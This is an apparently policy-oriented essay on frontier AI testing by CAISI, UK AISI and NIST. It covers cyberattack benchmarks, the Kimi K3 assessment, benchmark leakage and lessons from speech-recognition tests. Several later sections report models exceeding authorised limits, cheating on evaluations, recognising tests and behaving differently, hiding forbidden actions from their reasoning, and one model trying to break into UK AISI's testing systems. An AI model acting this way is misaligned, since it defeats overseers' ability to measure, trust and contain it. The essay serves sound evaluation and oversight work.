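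CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by *The Information* that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

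All of this comes from unnamed people, although the two accounts broadly agree. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would find it hard to detect interference while the reports remain unpublished.

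The administration also has not explained how it will check compliance with the voluntary safety pact it made with leading AI companies in September. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of trends, draws on two years of this work. If CAISI's budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's, the British government spends roughly $80 million a year on UK AISI.

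UK AISI tests models' cyberattack skills in two ways. It describes a set of narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, where each task needs a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Many such tests use a "capture the flag" format, in which a successful attack reveals a hidden piece of text, so a computer can check the answer. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. A model has to plan and carry out a long attack on these networks by itself.

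UK AISI has continued to publish scores for individual American models. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports the institute's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the hardest narrow tasks, the model succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. It also finished a reverse engineering task, which involves working out what a program does without its original code, in 10 minutes 22 seconds. The institute estimated that the task would take a human expert about 12 hours.

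The gap of 2.8 percentage points between the two models means little unless each model made at least about 2,000 attempts, the number needed for significance at the usual 5% level if the attempts were independent. The comparison with the human expert covers only one task, but it is more informative because the expert's 12 hours is about 70 times as long as the model took.

GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", a range that imitates an attack on a company, in two of ten attempts. No model succeeded on "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. A test that every model fails cannot rank them, but it will show when one first succeeds.

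Testers need the developer's help to find out the most a closed model can do. The public version has safeguards that make it refuse many requests, so a low score could mean either that the model was unable to carry out an attack or that it refused to. Testers can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. The institute has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it chose as candidates for the most capable open-weight model in this field.

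Institutes in several countries also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST announced that the network had published a list of key practices and open questions. Common practices make it easier for institutes to rely on each other's results or test a model jointly.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model and reported their results on 23 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests, partly because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

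One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, or exploit. It gets credit for steps along the way, such as reaching the faulty code, then crashing the program, then reading and changing memory it should not have access to. The last and most serious step is running any code on the target.

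In the other test, "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. A human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and may process up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
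| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, tasks where the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, attacks completed | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) is the source of the American average on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never reached the last step, so it earned its 32% entirely on the earlier ones.

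The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is much too large to be chance. For a given average score, the standard error is largest if every task is either fully solved or not solved at all. Even then, the standard error of the difference between two models on 41 independent tasks would be about 10 percentage points. By the same calculation, Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 could easily be luck. A proper comparison would be task by task, as in NIST's speech tests, and might be more decisive. Kimi K3 also got six steps further on the range, which makes a real advantage more likely.

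If Kimi K3 had a 7% chance of completing the exploit in each task, it would still score 0 out of 41 about one time in twenty, so that score doesn't show that it could never complete one. The result on the range is even less certain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If Kimi K3 were as good as the American model that succeeded six times, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 6% of comparisons, and if it were as good as the model that succeeded seven times, in 2%. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten are not significantly better than Kimi K3's one.

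UK AISI and CAISI also combined results into one rating of each model's cyber ability, using a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. Each task gets a difficulty and each model an ability, both on the same scale. In the simplest version,

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding at it. If the model's ability is 400 points higher than the difficulty, its odds are ten to one, or a 91% chance, and if it is 400 points lower, its chance is 9%. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, it can compare models that have taken different sets of tasks.

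Kimi K3's rating has a wider confidence interval than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models were tested on more tasks in more areas. But the interval is calculated as if one number could describe a model's ability at every kind of cyberattack. If Kimi K3 is unusually weak at exploiting browsers and better at other kinds of attack, its true rating could lie outside the interval.

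Contamination is another possible source of error. ExploitBench is public and uses real flaws found after 2023, so recent models' training data may include accounts of some of them. The scores don't show whether this helped one model more than another. The effect would have to be very large to reverse the main result, because the American models also got much further on the range.

The testers also ran the models under different conditions. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but left Kimi K3's on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An ordinary user of the public American models would meet more refusals, so for a criminal choosing between publicly available models, Kimi K3's disadvantage could be smaller than the table suggests.

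The model's one complete attack is still significant. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. A real company might be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders or security software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure the attack was possible.

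## Which features of the speech tests carry over to frontier AI

Freiesleben and Zezulka trace today's AI benchmarks to DARPA's common task method, and NIST staff draw on their past test rounds when advising on new ones. Most of the more specific comparisons between speech tests and tests of frontier AI are inferences, because recent studies of language-model testing were done for other purposes.

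### Keeping the test data blind

DARPA's speech researchers only had to keep test recordings out of training sets they had put together themselves. Developers of language models collect so much text that they may not know whether it includes a test.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an experiment on four base models, which are trained on text but not yet taught to follow instructions. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example". The DeepSeek and Tencent models reproduced 9% and 7%.

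The researchers then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This is strong evidence that ERNIE's training data included the questions. But the 16.6-point drop overstates how much the leak helped, because the model might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Its accuracy on the other questions can be calculated from the published figures by dividing the recalculated score by the share of questions that did not leak.

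| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Share leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

The model did nearly as well on the questions it had not reproduced. It may have partly memorised those too, and only six HumanEval problems are left after removing the ones it reproduced. Even so, the new ranking is only weak evidence that the other three models are better.

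Controlled experiments measure the inflation more directly. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one in which researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and a second on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%, so training on the test raised scores a lot, but less than training on far more clean data did.

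Inflated scores do not always change the order of the models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on test questions in their original wording and in paraphrase. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and these scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording, on average. They then ranked 47 public models by each version of the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

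If all models have seen a test to about the same extent, their scores rise together. But the 47 models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and the four base models of 2026 differ greatly in how much they reproduce. Unequal exposure can change the rankings. One of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng switched to paraphrases.

Testing on blind data, which developers have not seen, is worth copying, but the data is hard to keep blind. In the speech tests, developers received the recordings, so each set could serve as a blind test only once. Testers of closed models have the same problem because, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out, their questions reach the developer in plain text. The developer can promise not to store them, but the tester has to trust that promise and everyone who handles the data. Outsiders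 also cannot reproduce results on private questions, as *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes. One compromise is to publish half of the questions. A model that does much better on that half may have trained on it.

AITE avoids the problem by having developers send their models to NIST, but the owners of the most valuable models may refuse. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received a frontier model's weights solely to protect a benchmark.

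A third arrangement uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check the fingerprint before one sends in the model and the other sends in the questions. Only the agreed results come out. In a pilot of this arrangement, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private safety questions from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks.

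The method protects both sides as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In the pilot, though, Google owned both the model and the cloud, its services helped to verify the fingerprint, and some of its code was closed to inspection, so the testers still had to trust Google to some extent. Google also employs half of the paper's authors. The pilot did not test the method across many linked machines, which the largest models would need.

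Until such methods mature, writing new questions for each round is probably the safest course for closed models, as it was for speech. But new questions will not always expose a developer who trained on the old ones. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a model that its developers deliberately trained on test sets. The model's scores also rose on some benchmarks that were not part of that training, by up to 17 points on one.

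### A public score that developers try to raise

Speech laboratories improved quickly once they could score themselves whenever they liked. A public test could also speed up progress on a safety property that everyone wants, such as an AI agent staying within the limits its user has set. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a company test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If a neutral body ran a test like this, every developer would have a reason to improve on it and the public could compare the results.

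Developers, and sometimes models, can also learn from a public test how to score well without doing the task. R&D World reports that researchers at Berkeley have built a scanner that looks for such weaknesses in tests of AI agents. It also cites a 2025 finding that older models had exploited the scoring in up to 100% of attempts at certain tasks where they could see the scoring program. NIST could safely give away its speech scoring program because the way it counted errors did not reveal what anyone had said.

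Improving a score is harmful if the test measures a dangerous ability. A developer who keeps every change that raises a model's score for breaking into software is making the model better at attacks. ExploitBench, the public test of attacks on Chrome, gives some reason for concern. Leading American models averaged 76% on it in the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 100% among the model's achievements, next to its results in mathematics and computer use.

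This does not show that ExploitBench guided the model's training. GPT-6 Astra improved on many tests at once, and companies that defend software also want a model that can find flaws in it. The idea that a public test would speed up dangerous work is an inference from speech recognition, and whether this happens in AI is unknown. Researchers could investigate by comparing progress on attack skills covered by public tests with progress on similar skills covered only by private tests.

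When testing for dangerous abilities, the cautious choice is to keep the questions private and release results rarely. A developer who learns one number every few months cannot use it to choose between hundreds of small changes. According to NIST, CAISI already mixes public and private tasks in its own version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. The public, and attackers, can still learn from a published total score which model is most capable.

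### A single agreed score

In 1991, researchers could see that hidden Markov models were beating segment models because both were scored by word error rate on the same sentences. They could not have made that comparison in 1976. Officials would like an equally simple measure for AI safety, but it is hard to decide what they could conclude from such a number.

Psychologists and educators have a body of work on this, called validity theory. In the version Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to AI, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, and the test itself is neither valid nor invalid. They write the argument as

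score + further assumptions → conclusion

A broader conclusion needs more assumptions, and one false assumption can defeat it. The table applies their scheme to staying within set limits, using OpenAI's result of 0%.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model would rarely go too far on new tasks of the same kind | The test tasks played no part in its training, represent tasks of that kind and are numerous enough |
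| It would rarely do so on other tests of the same property | Results hold up when the tasks and the scoring change |
| It stays within limits in general | The tests cover the ways agents go too far, and count the ones that matter |
| A company should let it work unsupervised | The remaining risk is acceptable for that use, for everyone it affects |

Even the first conclusion needs a large test. If a model stayed within its limits in all 300 independent test cases, the true rate at which it exceeds them could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would exceed its limits about 10,000 times in a million similar tasks.

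The second conclusion is already doubtful for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exceeded its limits in 48% of cases on OpenAI's test, but UK AISI caught it trying to break the rules in only 12.6% of runs on a different set of tasks. Both figures may be right, since OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were difficult or impossible, but neither is a general rate for the model. The last conclusion depends on the use as well as the model, because a failure rate that is tolerable in photo-sorting software might be unacceptable in software that controls a power station.

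Freiesleben and Zezulka find that rankings often carry over to new data better than the scores themselves. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image recognition test, from new photographs, models did about 11 to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. This is more reassuring for someone choosing the best model than for an official deciding whether a model is safe enough, who needs the scores to carry over too. GALE had a similar problem, since its two groups of editors agreed on the order of the teams but not on whether the teams had passed.

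The software that connects a model to a test can also change the model's score. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the operator of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with a version adapted to the provider. OpenAI's launch page gives the higher score. AI testers could adopt the rule from NIST's 1993 speech tests, which required a baseline result under fixed conditions and allowed an optional second result.

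People who have run tests disagree about how many scores are enough. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* reports that, at a 2021 meeting, Jack Clark of Anthropic preferred many fairly reliable tests to a few very reliable ones. Jonathan Fiscus, who had worked on NIST's speech tests, drew a different lesson from past rounds and advised starting with a small problem that researchers can solve, then making it harder. A set of narrow tests, each with a stated purpose, can combine the two approaches. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that benchmarks began as a way to get away from grand claims about general intelligence, yet researchers now use benchmark scores to make such claims again.

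### Explaining methods at a workshop

Each round of NIST's tests ended with a meeting where teams explained their methods, so laboratories could adopt each other's improvements. At the 2021 workshop, Ellen Voorhees of NIST said that a modest government investment in the text retrieval tests had led to a much larger amount of research.

Frontier developers have much stronger reasons to withhold their training methods than participants in the speech tests had. These methods are trade secrets, and explaining how a model became better at breaking into computers could help attackers. The text retrieval tests let companies enter for scoring only, without disclosing their methods, and tests of frontier AI would probably need a similar option.

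Secrecy already limits what outside testers can report about frontier AI, whereas in 1991 NIST did not need a laboratory's consent to print "LATE" beside its results. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave it a version without the usual restrictions, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

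Developers could explain some of their methods at a workshop without revealing how to build a more capable model. For example, METR credits OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of models, reporting incidents, and not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training might teach the model to conceal its intentions. Developers might still hesitate, because disclosing incidents could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits.

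Testers have less to lose by sharing, and some already do. Institutes from several countries met in Seoul to work on common practices, according to UK AISI. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman explained how models had got around CAISI's tests. The developers of CVE-Bench had recently closed similar loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt their changes. This is much like the speech workshops, except that the testers are the ones sharing what they learn.

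National security is a good reason to hide test questions, but not to hide all the rules. Under a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, NIST would consult the security agencies and then publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to powerful models. The cyber benchmark would stay secret.

### A test subject that can recognise the test

A speech recogniser processed a recording the same way whether it came from NIST or a customer, but a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. That would undermine even a blind test with a well-chosen metric.

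In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked questions about where each came from. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest closed model outscored its older ones.

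Part of this may come from writing style. When the researchers had six models judge one another's real sessions, the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues corrected for this, but their results still show only that a model can recognise a test when asked, not that it thinks about the question while working.

How often a model recognizes a test and how often it says so unprompted can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from UK AISI for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the share of runs in which the model brought it up unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who searched the transcripts only for such remarks would have concluded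 that awareness was declining.

A model can mislead testers even if it sometimes fails to tell tests from real use. Suppose it recognizes 80% of tests, mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. It would look safe in 80% of tests but behave badly in 80% of real conversations.

It is less clear whether models behave this way. *SayDo* (2026) describes tests of models that control simulated robots. In dangerous tasks where the researchers could read the model's reasoning, that reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of episodes where the model kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes with such suspicion and 39% of the others. If one episode in five involved suspicion, the overall unsafe rate would be 36%, three percentage points below the rate without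 it. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because more obviously dangerous tasks could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, the model guessed that it was in a test, decided that it was supposed to obey, and took the dangerous action.

Experiments that directly change a model's reasoning have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had little effect on open-weight models' answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which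 mentions the same case, calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of any behavioural test.

Models also try to raise their scores by breaking the rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* calls this cheating without implying that the model means to deceive. The institute used an automatic monitor to look for it in cybersecurity tests where nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, since the monitor could have missed some cases. UK AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

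Asking a model about its cheating is not a reliable check, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning is not enough either, since GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. UK AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

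An attempt to cheat affects the score only if it succeeds. Hamin and Edelman found that successful cheating was fairly rare in CAISI's older logs. On 498 programming tasks, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by satisfying the automatic checks without properly fixing the program, which added about one percentage point to its score. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating had a very large effect. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

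| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities involved in AI research as "getting harder to measure".

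In the speech tests, NIST had to trust laboratories not to tune their systems on the test recordings. Testers now also have to watch the model, even when its developer is honest, and protect their own computers from it. In one misconfigured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems, but did no damage. UK AISI also reported that in a separate incident on 28 July 2026, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do, which made the test more realistic but also riskier.

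These problems make good safety scores harder to interpret. METR wrote in June that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra's fall from 48% to 0% on OpenAI's test could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. A tester could disguise the same tasks as ordinary work and check whether the rate stays at 0%.

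### Is NIST the right model?

Critics of having NIST test frontier AI argue that its well-known face recognition tests are a poor guide. Each photograph in those tests shows a known person, so a match is either right or wrong, and the government already had millions of labelled faces. There is no comparable set of correct answers for how persuasive a language model is, and the government has no special supply of text. The critics add that NIST has fallen behind universities and companies on most other AI tests, and that government moves more slowly than AI does.

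They also criticise NIST's handwriting data. The training samples came from census employees and the test samples from high-school students. The computer scientist Yann LeCun rearranged the data into a set called MNIST, which became much more popular.

NIST's language tests partly answer the first objection. The air travel tests needed a rulebook to settle what questions meant, and GALE relied on human editors, so NIST has long experience of scoring tasks with more than one acceptable answer. But GALE also shows how uncertain such scores can be. The handwriting criticism is weaker than it looks, because testing on people unlike those in the training data better matches real use. The speech tests had more trouble when test speakers were too similar to the training speakers.

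The complaint about speed is harder to answer. Panellists at NIST's own workshop said that new models appear faster than anyone can build adequate tests for them. AITE has started small, and NIST will test more models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. But private testers are also struggling to keep up, as METR's experience shows.

Another objection is that a precise standard test gives different testers the same result but is also easy for a model to learn. Experts who improvise their tests are harder to prepare for, but two of them may reach different conclusions. In Babel, teams knew the rules in advance but not the language. People testing AI could similarly get some of the benefits of both approaches by publishing the procedure and scoring rules but changing the tasks each time.

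The critics would rather have the government pay universities and companies to build benchmarks, for instance through prize competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* also favours competitions, though mainly as a way to avoid leaked test data. Outside groups could probably work faster and cover subjects that NIST's staff do not know well. But some sell services to AI developers, and any benchmark they publish in full will soon end up in training data.

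The government could instead pay outsiders to write the questions and have a public body hold them, run the tests and report the results. None of the proposals cites the speech tests as a precedent for this, but DARPA's programmes divided the work between LDC and NIST in much the same way. The arrangement would need steady funding rather than a one-off prize, because a blind test needs new questions whenever the old ones leak.
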